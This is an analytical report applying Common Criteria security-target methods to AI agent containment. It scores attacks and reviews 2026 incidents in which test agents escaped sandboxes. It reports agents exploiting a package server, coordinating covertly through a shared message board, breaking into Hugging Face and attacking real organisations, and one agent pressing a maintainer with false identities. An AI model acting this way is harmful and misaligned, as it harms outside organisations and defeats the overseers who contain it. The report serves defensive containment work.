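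The official documents did not even agree on whether users could be trusted. In the validation report, the National Information Assurance Partnership defined "a relatively benign environment" as one in which every user is cleared for the level of information on the system. It added that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the controls, which is hard to reconcile with A.COOP. A buyer asking whether the certificate covered a dishonest employee could have found support for either answer.

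The assumptions met the formal rules, since they concerned the environment, the profile included matching objectives, and anyone could read them. The rules therefore allow a claim whose assumptions are false for most of the people who rely on it.

### What developers of agents assume

Agent developers make assumptions of six main types, and test agents reached real systems in 2026 when some of these failed.

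The most common assumption is that the infrastructure is sound, meaning the processor, the virtual machine software and the cloud provider's systems. Most developers cannot avoid this assumption, but the components they rely on come with their own assumptions. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor who combines evaluated components must either repeat each component's assumptions or deal with them. Suppose a company gives an agent an account on a shared server whose operating system has a certificate like that of Windows 2000. Under that certificate's assumptions, authorised users are cooperative, and administrators are neither careless nor hostile. The agent is now an authorised user, so it must meet the first assumption, and if it has administrator rights it must also meet the second. Another example is A.NO_DEV_TOOLS in ISO/IEC's draft guide, the assumption that the environment contains no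 tools that let ordinary users add new functions to the system. A coding agent writes and runs programs, so its developer cannot rely on any component that needs this assumption.

Developers also assume they can trust third-party services, including package servers, search engines and, for many companies, the model provider. When a vendor cannot get a component evaluated because the evidence is unavailable, the Common Criteria lets the vendor place it in the operational environment, with an objective that it work as intended. This objective is too vague for an agent, because a package server can work as intended and still pass the agent's messages to the outside. The developer should state what the service must not do, for instance that a package server may deliver requested files but must not forward anything the agent sends.

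Another assumption is that credentials are confined, meaning that the agent holds only the keys it needs and each key opens only what its label indicates. This can become false without any attack, for example when an engineer widens a key's permissions for an urgent job and forgets to narrow them again. This assumption is also one of the easiest to check, since the operator can try each key on systems it should not open.

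The assumption that staff respond to alerts is often too broad to be true. ISO/IEC's draft guide includes an assumption, A.NO_POOR_ADMINISTRATION, that administrators have the skills, training, time and resources for all their duties and perform every one correctly. Few organisations have such administrators. A more useful assumption is that somebody on duty, at any hour, acknowledges an alert within ten minutes and has the authority to stop the agent. Even if this holds, an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 120 calls in ten minutes, so the developer has to consider what those calls could do.

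Developers who test one run at a time usually assume that runs cannot influence one another. But thousands of an agent's runs may share a package cache, a repository and sometimes a memory file that carries notes from one run to the next. If one run leaves an altered library in the cache, a later run may use it. Developers then learn little about the whole series from testing isolated runs, because a plan too long for one run can continue in the next.

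The remaining type of assumption is about the model. A developer may assume that it lacks a capability ("the model cannot find an unknown flaw in the virtual machine software") or a disposition ("the model will not try to leave the sandbox").

### Whether a developer may assume anything about the model

If the model is part of the target, "The model will not try to leave the sandbox" is a claim about the target's behaviour, so under the rules the developer must either submit it for testing or withdraw it.

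A developer might respond by drawing the boundary around the sandbox and scaffold, leaving the model outside. The standard's wording seems to permit this, since it accepts assumptions about parts of the product outside the target. Many companies also build agents on another company's model and lack access to the evidence an evaluator would want. Windows 2000 even provides a precedent for assuming that users will cooperate.

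The assumption still defeats the purpose of the claim. A sandbox exists for cases where the model does something it should not, just as a firewall exists for untrusted traffic. The rule against assuming that a firewall connects only to trusted devices binds only vendors who follow a profile. A developer without one could formally evade the rule, but the reason for it would still apply. Also, nobody in the environment could uphold the assumption. An employer can train or dismiss a careless user, but a customer can do neither with a vendor's model. If the vendor trained the model, the vendor should supply evidence about it.

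A limit on the model's skill belongs in the description of the threat agent, not in the assumptions. A developer could reasonably argue that every claim has to limit the adversary somewhere, because no sandbox withstands unlimited skill. The Common Criteria provides a place for that limit. It describes threat agents by attributes such as expertise, resources and opportunity, and requires a vulnerability analysis that matches the description. Instead of assuming that the model cannot find an unknown flaw, the developer can state that the claim covers models up to a measured level of ability, and attach the measurements. Evaluators can then examine the evidence, and a more capable model clearly falls outside the claim. The evidence may still be weak, because a model that testers could not get to find a flaw in two days might find one if it had two months.

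Statements about a model's disposition are harder to defend in either place, and a containment claim should not depend on them. The standard lists motivation among the attributes of a threat agent, so a developer could describe the adversary as a model with no motivation to leave. But instructions planted in a single web page can supply that motivation, and tests of disposition cover only the situations that testers thought to construct. Evidence of good behaviour belongs in the separate claim about how the agent uses its permitted tools.

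### Four tests for a good assumption

The Windows 2000 assumptions satisfied the formal rules and failed most customers, so a developer of agents needs stricter tests.

An assumption must be specific enough for customers to compare it with their own systems, as the evaluators' manual already requires. "Credentials are managed securely" is too vague, because two honest engineers could look at the same server and disagree about whether it is true.

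**The assumption has an owner.** The owner should be a role with the power to make the assumption true. The Common Criteria requires an objective for the environment but doesn't require naming a person to achieve it. Microsoft made administrators responsible for A.PEER, which most of them could have made true only by disconnecting their company from the internet.

**Somebody can check the assumption while the system is in operation.** The standard does not require this. One check at installation is not enough, because the assumption has to hold throughout operation. An administrator could have checked A.PEER at any time by listing the server's connections to outside systems. There was no similar check for A.COOP, because users who intend to misuse their access look like everyone else until they do it.

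**Each assumption has a stated consequence if false.** Under ISO/IEC's draft guide, an assumption is necessary only if an attacker could succeed were it untrue, so the developer can delete any whose failure would do no harm. For each one that remains, the developer should state what the agent could reach if it failed, so that operators know whether to stop the agent at once or finish the day's work first.

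Applied to the vague sentence about credentials, the tests produce something like this:

> No file, environment variable or shared folder that the agent can read holds a credential valid outside the test account. The head of the platform team owns this assumption, and an automated scan checks it before each run and every hour during the run. If the assumption is false, the agent can do whatever the credential permits. Operators then stop all runs, revoke the credential and treat the containment claim as void for every run since the last clean scan.

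Once an assumption is this precise, the developer can often enforce it. If software can scan for credentials before a run, it can also block the run when it finds any. The scan then becomes one of the target's functions, and evaluators can test it. A narrower assumption usually remains.

| Common assumption | What the developer can enforce | What the developer still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The infrastructure is sound | Install security updates before each run and give the agent no administrator rights | The processor and virtual machine software have no flaw that an adversary of the stated strength can exploit |
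| Third-party services are trustworthy | Replace the live package server with a read-only store of approved libraries | The approved libraries contain nothing harmful |
| Credentials are confined | Scan for stray keys and issue keys that expire when the run ends | The scan recognises every kind of key in use |
| Staff respond to alerts | Pause the agent automatically until somebody acknowledges the alert | The person who acknowledges it understands what happened |
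| Runs cannot influence one another | Destroy the sandbox, its cache and its memory files after each run | The work that one run delivers carries no hidden instructions to the next |
| The model will not try to leave | Design the barrier to withstand any output the model produces | Nothing about the model's intentions |

Enforcing an assumption costs money and sometimes makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent without a memory file has to relearn a project every morning, so a developer may reasonably decide to keep the file. Runs can then influence one another, and the developer has to drop the assumption that they cannot and test the runs as a series.

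## Excluded threats and the strength of attacker assumed

Even a claim with well-made assumptions does not cover every threat. The threats it leaves out are excluded threats, whether or not the document states the exclusion. A security target can exclude threats in four ways, some much harder for a reader to detect than others.

### Four ways a threat drops out

A developer may leave a threat off the list, and the tracing rule cannot detect the omission. ISO/IEC wrote its guide for authors because the edition of the standard then in force explained what a security target must contain but not how to create one. The guide gives advice on choosing a method of threat analysis and identifying the participants, but authors do not have to follow it. Readers can detect an unlisted threat only by comparing the document with their own list. For example, a containment document might cover careless users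 and outsiders who plant instructions in web pages, and seem complete, but omit the possibility that the model looks for a way out by itself.

A threat can also be excluded because it falls outside the evaluation boundary. If a developer submits a sandbox for evaluation and leaves the package server in the operational environment, an attack through the package server does not count against the claim. Readers can find this exclusion by comparing the description of the target with the product they bought, provided they know that the product needs a package server.

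Other threats arise only in configurations that nobody evaluated. A security target may name several configurations, and evaluators must check that the product they test is consistent with them. Under the Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, the laboratory must also meet any objectives for the environment that apply to the test. For example, the test network must have only one outside connection if an objective requires it, though an objective about users' security clearances may not matter in a laboratory. Evaluators therefore test the product with such assumptions satisfied, and their results are unlikely to include an attack that depends on one being false. A customer who switches on a browser tool that was off during testing has left the evaluated configuration, but can discover this only if the security target lists the settings.

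The remaining threats require more effort from an attacker than the claimed level covers. The security target states this exclusion only as a code such as AVA_VAN.3, or as an assurance level that includes the code. The laboratory may know of specific flaws of this kind, which the manual calls residual vulnerabilities. These are known weaknesses that an attacker of the assumed strength cannot exploit in the intended environment. Evaluators record them in a technical report for the certification body, and customers do not normally receive that report.

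### How evaluators score an attack

Attack potential is the Common Criteria score for the effort an attack needs. Evaluators rate the attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month and 7 for two months; then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
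| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible here) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. Evaluators may award the 8 points for multiple experts only when the attack needs expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

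Knowledge of the target is what the attacker knows about the particular product. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know critical information. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Standard equipment is anything readily available, such as a debugger. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke equipment may have to be specially made.

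The total places the attack in one of five bands. AVA_VAN, the part of the assurance catalogue that governs vulnerability analysis, has five levels. The table shows what happens to a product when an attack with a given score succeeds against it.

| Points | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
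| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

To choose a level, an author scores every attack that the product must withstand, takes the highest total and claims resistance to at least the band that contains it. The evaluators then draw up and score their own attack scenarios, and run penetration tests where they need to confirm the analysis. The product fails if even one attack within the claimed range succeeds. For example, a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

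AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to a Basic attacker, but evaluators search more thoroughly at AVA_VAN.2. They look for known weaknesses in public sources at AVA_VAN.1, and at AVA_VAN.2 they also consider general types of flaw and their experience of similar products. They follow up parts of the design that concern them at AVA_VAN.3, and work through all the design evidence by a planned method at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

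Most buyers see only the evaluation assurance level (EAL). The summary table in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) assigns AVA_VAN.1 to EAL1, AVA_VAN.2 to EAL2 and EAL3, AVA_VAN.3 to EAL4, AVA_VAN.4 to EAL5, and AVA_VAN.5 to EAL6 and EAL7. An EAL4 certificate under the current edition therefore excludes every attack rated at 14 points or more, unless the developer has added a higher AVA_VAN level.

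These values come from the 2022 edition of the manual. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board has since corrected cross-references in the scoring annex but has not changed the points. Laboratories still use that edition. *Current certifications*, a list from the test laboratory Combitech, gives the 2022 manual as the basis for an authentication product and office printers with 2026 certification numbers. In May 2026, ISO/IEC published a new edition of its version of the manual, changing the annex from informative to binding.

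The points are rough, and the manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for particular technologies and environments. Its own example does not match its table. Users of a system log in with a number of at least four different digits, excluding sequences such as 4567, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case. The system locks after repeated failures, so an attacker can try only 60 numbers an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point and places it below Basic. Under the table, the attack gets 2 points, 1 for the time and 1 for the "easy" access in the description, and Basic starts at 0. The login fails at every level either way, but near the edge of a band one point can decide the result.

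### The same attack with and without an agent

A hypothetical attack breaks out of the virtual machine running a coding agent. A specialist in processor hardware and a specialist in virtual machine software need two months to find the flaw and build the attack. They use design documents that the vendor shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, a large set of programs written for the attack, and a few hours of access to the running system.

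Now suppose somebody with no security training gives the job to a capable agent, which finishes within a week.

| Factor | Two specialists | Layman with a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 8 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
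| **Total** | **23, High** | **9, Basic** |

The attack drops three bands. The agent's speed alone would have reduced the total to 17 and its expertise alone to 15, both in the Moderate band.

Suppose the developer of the virtual machine claims AVA_VAN.3. If the attack is rated at 23 points, it is outside the claim, so the product can pass even though the attack works. If the same attack is rated at 9 points, it refutes the claim, and would refute even a claim of AVA_VAN.1, although the virtual machine has not changed. An exclusion justified by the difficulty of an attack therefore depends on the tools attackers have, which the developer does not control.

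The Common Criteria manual supports the lower score, although an evaluator could reply that the attack still needs expertise and that the agent supplies it. Counting the agent as multiple experts would give 17 points, and the AVA_VAN.3 claim would hold. Under the manual, however, one factor can substitute for another, and evaluators use the combination with the lower score. An attacker may also need little expertise if other people have created an attack tool and distributed it freely. An agent that anybody can rent is close to such a tool. If its operator must be proficient in security, the total rises to 12, or Enhanced-Basic, and the claim still fails.

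The 4 points for equipment may also be too many, since the agent can write the programs during the same week. The manual gives hundreds of PCs linked across the internet as an example of specialised equipment, but today anyone with a cloud account can rent that much computing power. Without those points the total is 5.

The scoring is even less favourable when the adversary is the contained model. Its expertise is already inside the sandbox, and it has access for the whole run. Elapsed time also understates its effort, because a hundred copies working in parallel can do a hundred days of work in one day.

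A faster attack can also invalidate an exclusion that doesn't depend on points. In one of the manual's examples, a key changes every week and the attack on it takes two weeks. The window of opportunity is therefore "none", and the attack counts as impossible whatever its other scores. If an agent can do the same work in two days, it can finish before the key changes, and the exclusion no longer holds.

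A developer who excludes a threat because it is difficult should publish the total, the five values behind it and the most capable model an attacker is assumed to have. Customers can then recalculate the total when a better model appears. Without these values, a phrase such as "sophisticated attacks are out of scope" could cover almost any attack that later succeeds.

Evaluation bodies already adapt the scoring to particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has its own final table and range of values. In September 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project to define an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning. That project concerns AI as the target of an attack. A table for agents as attackers would need levels based on what a model can achieve with a stated amount of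 computing and time, because levels such as "layman" and "expert" describe people.

### Sound and unsound reasons for excluding a threat

Every claim has to exclude some threats, and difficulty is only one reason to exclude them. A sound reason is a fact about the asset or its surroundings: another party covers the threat, it is physically impossible in this environment, or the loss would be small. It is unsound to exclude a threat for the developer's convenience, whether because it is hard to test, because the product would fail, or because nobody asked about it.

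Even sound reasons for excluding a threat need support. If another party covers the threat, that party should have agreed to this in writing, because otherwise two companies may each leave it to the other. If the threat is physically impossible, somebody must be able to check the fact that makes it so, such as the absence of a network cable. If the loss is small, it must be small for whoever bears it, often the customer. The Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) counts moving an asset out of reach as one way to remove a threat. A developer who has done this can list the threat and explain how the design removes it, which gives customers more information than an exclusion would.

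A threat that is hard to test may lack evidence, but it still exists, and the honest course is to list it as untested. If a developer expects the product to fail, customers need to know. The standard sometimes encourages vendors to excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked about the threat, because exact conformance stops them from adding threats that the protection profile lacks. They can still describe those threats in a separate document.

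Security targets typically assume that administrators always follow the rules, as the Common Criteria Maintenance Board notes, although some assume less trust. The standard lists a system administrator who violates users' privacy as an example of a threat, so a security target can include insiders. A developer can reasonably leave the customer's staff to the customer, who hires and supervises them. That reason doesn't cover the developer's own engineers, who could weaken the sandbox before it ships. From EAL3 upwards, the Common Criteria requires evaluators to examine the security of the developer's workplace. They may visit the site to check who can change the source code and whether development is separate from testing, and the manual's sample checklist includes whether the fence is high enough. An AI company that excludes sabotage by its own staff is therefore asking for more trust than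 many firewall vendors are given.

**Side channels** are leaks through effects such as timing, power use or radio emissions. Whether a developer can exclude them depends on the asset. If an agent can signal out of its sandbox at one bit per second, it would need about 250,000 years to send a terabyte, so the developer can dismiss that loss. But it could send a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. In some places, the developer can soundly exclude side channels because they are physically impossible. One of the standard's sample assumptions puts the product in a room designed to minimise electromagnetic emanations. Running the sandbox alone on a computer would do something similar for timing, since there would be no other programs to spy on or signal to. On a shared cloud server, the developer may have no reason to exclude side channels except that they are hard to test.

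**Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a complete copy can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it or shut it down. Many companies rent a model that runs on the provider's servers and returns only its output. An agent in such a company's sandbox has no weights to copy, and the provider is responsible for protecting them. The company can therefore exclude weight theft if the provider's own claim covers it. An AI developer that runs agents on its internal research computers cannot make the same exclusion, because the weights may be within the agents' reach, the loss would be large, and no other party protects them.

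**Coordination between agents.** Agents might divide a forbidden task among themselves and pass messages through shared files. A developer can exclude this as impossible if only one agent runs at a time and nothing survives from one run to the next. Otherwise, developers usually exclude it because it is hard to test, since even twenty agents form 190 pairs. Neither that difficulty nor the attack-potential score justifies excluding the threat. Under the manual, several proficient people still count only as proficient, so an attack gets no extra points for needing a group of moderately skilled agents. The manual also warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may deserve a lower rating together because one can make another easier to exploit. When the agents belong to different companies, each developer may believe that the other has covered the threat. It should stay on both developers'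 lists, marked as untested if necessary.

**Persuasion of a human reviewer.** An agent that wants a harmful change approved can write a misleading explanation for the person who checks it. Customers choose and train their reviewers, but the developer supplies the agent that writes to them and could measure how often reviewers approve harmful changes under realistic conditions, so this threat is not only the customer's responsibility. The developer also cannot exclude the attack as too difficult, since an attack that needs one plausible message and no special knowledge scores 0. The developer can justify the exclusion by reducing the possible loss, for example by letting a single approval release changes only to a test system, where someone else can undo them.

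### Whether to publish the exclusions

Security staff may object that a list of exclusions shows attackers where to look. The objection has some merit for AI agents, because a model could read the list while working or learn it in training.

The attack-potential table allows a rough estimate of the damage. In the worked example, publishing the restricted design documents would take 3 points off each total. The specialists' attack would fall from 23 to 20 and remain High, and the agent's would fall from 9 to 6 and remain Basic. Publishing critical information takes off more points. An attack that scores 25, including 11 for critical knowledge, falls to 14 when that knowledge becomes public, dropping from Beyond High to Moderate. The damage therefore comes mainly from publishing closely held details, which a useful list of exclusions does not need.

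A developer can name a class of threat without explaining how to carry it out. A customer who reads "This claim does not cover timing channels between sandboxes on the same computer" knows enough to decide to rent a separate computer. A skilled attacker learns very little from the same sentence, since they would probably try timing channels anyway. Attackers can also discover a gap by experiment, whereas customers who do not know about it have no reason to protect themselves.

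Common Criteria schemes let a vendor publish a sanitised security target, often called a "security target lite", while the laboratory and the certification body work from the full document. The vendor can remove or paraphrase proprietary technical detail, but the public version must still let readers understand the product's security properties and the scope of the evaluation.

Agent developers could adopt the same arrangement. The public version would list each excluded class of threat, the reason for excluding it and the party that covers it, if any. The full version would add alarm thresholds, the attack descriptions behind the scores and any unfixed flaws. The developer would give the full version to evaluators and to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and should keep it out of training data and any repository that the agents can read.

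Unfixed flaws are the hardest to disclose, because even a short description may help an attacker. The developer can reasonably delay publication until a fix is ready, but should tell affected customers at once which part of the claim no longer holds and when it will publish the full account.

A developer could also misuse sanitising to hide an embarrassing exclusion. An exclusion belongs in the public version if knowing about it would change how customers use the agent.

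## Which assumptions failed when test agents reached real systems in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into or interfered with outside organisations' systems while developers or contractors were testing the agents. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks simulated targets so that its developer can judge what damage it could do if misused. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, because the filters would hide its real ability. Preventing harm then depends almost entirely on the test environment. In the best-documented cases, the testers relied on a false assumption and also overlooked a threat.

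### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still install software libraries from an internal package server, which fetched them from outside. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it designed the controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block connections to prohibited destinations, and track each model's network activity. The stated aims do not cover an attack on the package server or cooperation between agents.

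From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the package server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to pass the test, often while working on tasks that seem to have had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI had treated the package server as a safe supporting service, although it was part of the barrier. The company needed either to test the server as part of the barrier or to state that the isolation depended on it.

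OpenAI also relied on the runs being separate, and intended to isolate the tens of thousands of agents it launched fully from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the package server as a message board. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

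In May, the agents had set up an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw. They left files for one another on the package server, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them. An engineer could have seen that this was possible by reading the settings, but the consequences were harder to foresee. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, could not have achieved some of what the group did, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Tests of single runs would not have revealed what the agents could do as a group.

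OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July and removed the shared credential from new runs, but agents had a new message board by 8 July. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could already exchange messages, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to the model. A developer who assumes that runs cannot influence one another therefore has to consider training as well as shared files.

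OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed.
- By 26 May, agents had succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
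- On 5 July, after the server had crashed under the agents' activity, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- Early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, a day after another alert. In early August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said the agents had used the message board without the company's knowledge. The technical report gives a narrower account, in which some staff had seen the message board but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know how significant it was.

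### The contractor's tests

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that these exercises had no internet access, but the connection was open, and some models attacked real organisations.

Four AI companies have disclosed or confirmed such incidents. Anthropic was the first to do so, on 30 July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs and affected three organisations. The review missed a fourth incident, from January. After finding it in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

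OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August with a case in which the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Meta's disclosure came a day later. It concerned the model Muse Spark 1.1 and an organisation that Meta did not name, according to a letter of 7 August from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google's model Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Google knew by July but confirmed it only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to press reports collected by Willison (2026).

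The companies blame a misconfiguration, but they may also have misunderstood one another. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed about it. Anthropic uses the words "misconfiguration" and "misunderstanding", and adds that neither side knew the connection was open. If the problem was a misconfiguration, somebody needs to test the settings, but fixing a misunderstanding requires both companies to sign the same description of the test.

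The invented name matched a real domain because of a separate mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but this check missed a little-known domain. Even a thorough check could have gone out of date, because anyone can register a matching domain later.

The classification of the open connection depends on who makes the containment claim. If Anthropic claims that its models are contained during outside tests, blocking the internet is a duty of the environment, which Irregular has to perform. If Irregular makes the claim, blocking the internet is a function of its own system, and its guarantee has failed. Without a written claim, each company could think that the other had checked.

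A single attempt to open an outside website from the test machine would probably have shown that the assumption was false. The incidents themselves were hard to spot. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, somebody who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 10% chance of finding one.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn part of that defence, concluding in a later assessment that Mythos 5, one of the four models involved, disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic nevertheless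 believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. The open connection invalidated the containment claim, and the model's recklessness is evidence against the separate claim about its behaviour.

### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident between 25 and 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

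None of these agents broke out of the sandbox or tried to. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and it had switched off the developers' filters. The narrow claim that the agents could not leave the sandbox would have remained true.

AISI did intend a wider boundary, which OpenAI describes as the simulated networks the agents had permission to attack, and nothing beyond them. The instructions named those networks and some systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. AISI explains that instructions on internet use had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which developers use to make a model act as they intend. AISI was therefore relying on an assumption about the models' disposition. It now holds that "good containment should not depend on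 the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

AISI also admits that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The original decision may have been reasonable, because a model that cannot run a long campaign against strangers poses little danger to them. That reason for excluding the threat no longer holds once a more capable model arrives.

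Other agents caused trouble through ordinary web access. According to Willison, OpenAI's agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis during what appears to have been a web research task. Willison also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Many websites accept text from anyone, so web access can let an agent write as well as read, which a developer may not expect.

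In June, an OpenAI agent on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that OpenAI took months to tell the Australian authorities. Until then, the government had no warning from OpenAI that it needed to protect data.

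### Sorting the failures

EDRM (2026), a legal technology organisation, distinguishes the OpenAI case, which involved an unknown software flaw, from the Anthropic case, which involved a wrong setting. Engineers can use that distinction to decide what to repair. The table instead sorts the three best-documented cases by the kind of statement that was false or missing, because people who write containment claims need to know what the testers should have written down.

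| Kind of failure | OpenAI's ExploitGym | Irregular's exercises | AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption stated and false | Agents in separate runs are isolated from one another | The model has no internet access; the target's name belongs to no real organisation | None |
| Assumption never stated | The package server can withstand the agents that use it | The model can reach its simulated target | Models with alignment training need no rules about using the internet |
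| Threat never listed | Agents in separate runs join in one attack | A model takes a real system for part of the exercise | An agent uses permitted access to deceive people outside the test |
| Duty of the environment not met | Staff stop the test when an alert shows that agents have crossed a boundary | Somebody confirms before each run that the connection is closed | Somebody reconsiders internet access whenever the models improve |

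Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's intention to isolate the runs, for example, counts here as a stated assumption but could also count as a property the system failed to maintain.

The testers also assumed that the agent could finish its task by legitimate means, which is not normally considered a security assumption. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when the model had trouble reaching its simulated target. AISI cautions that such obstacles do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. Still, a tester can check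 whether a task has a legitimate solution, and a list of assumptions for an agent should include that one exists.

OpenAI's published lessons mostly concern threats that defenders fail to list. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds in a straight line, or is limited by how much individual people can follow and coordinate. Agents can persist from one task to the next, share discoveries and combine weaknesses that seem minor on their own. OpenAI expects human attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and regards this as a credible near-term threat to businesses.

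It therefore recommends several independent controls for each security objective. Defenders should expect a model to find new flaws and to attack the controls themselves. In ExploitGym, isolation from the internet and separation between runs looked like independent controls, but both depended on the package server and failed when it did.

OpenAI also warns that establishing a guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap. It recommends continually using agents to attack the system to check whether its guarantees still hold. For a containment claim, this means widening the class of adversaries and continuing to check the assumptions after the evaluation.

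### Whether a written security target would have helped

A security target would have helped most in Irregular's exercises, provided that it did more than state the assumption that the model had no internet access. Anthropic had already written "no internet access" in the instructions to the model, but those instructions could not block a connection. A useful security target would have made a named person at Irregular responsible for the assumption and required a connection test before every run. Anthropic agrees that checking all routes to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular now plans to agree with its customers on each exercise's "setup, assumptions, and parameters".

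The tracing rule would have exposed the gap at AISI even though nobody had foreseen the threat. AISI already had a policy that agents attack only the simulated networks, and anyone writing a security target would have had to trace that policy to whatever enforced it. Because the agents had open internet access, only the model's own restraint enforced it.

The argument that a security target would not have helped is strongest for OpenAI. Writing one would not have revealed a flaw that nobody had found. OpenAI could have stated as an assumption that the package server had no vulnerability an agent could exploit, evaluators would have taken this as true, and the agents would still have reached the internet. Staff also already had the important facts. Responders knew about the message board by 27 June and knew by 5 July that the server had been under hostile control, so it is hard to see what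 they would have learned from a security target.

The argument about unknown flaws is convincing for May but much weaker for July. The flaws that agents used after the rebuild were new, but by then OpenAI knew that its agents could find flaws in this server. Anyone who had to sign the assumption again on 7 July would have contradicted that evidence. OpenAI had chosen the shared credential, so it was not an unknown flaw. An author who had to justify the claim that runs were separate would probably have asked what they shared.

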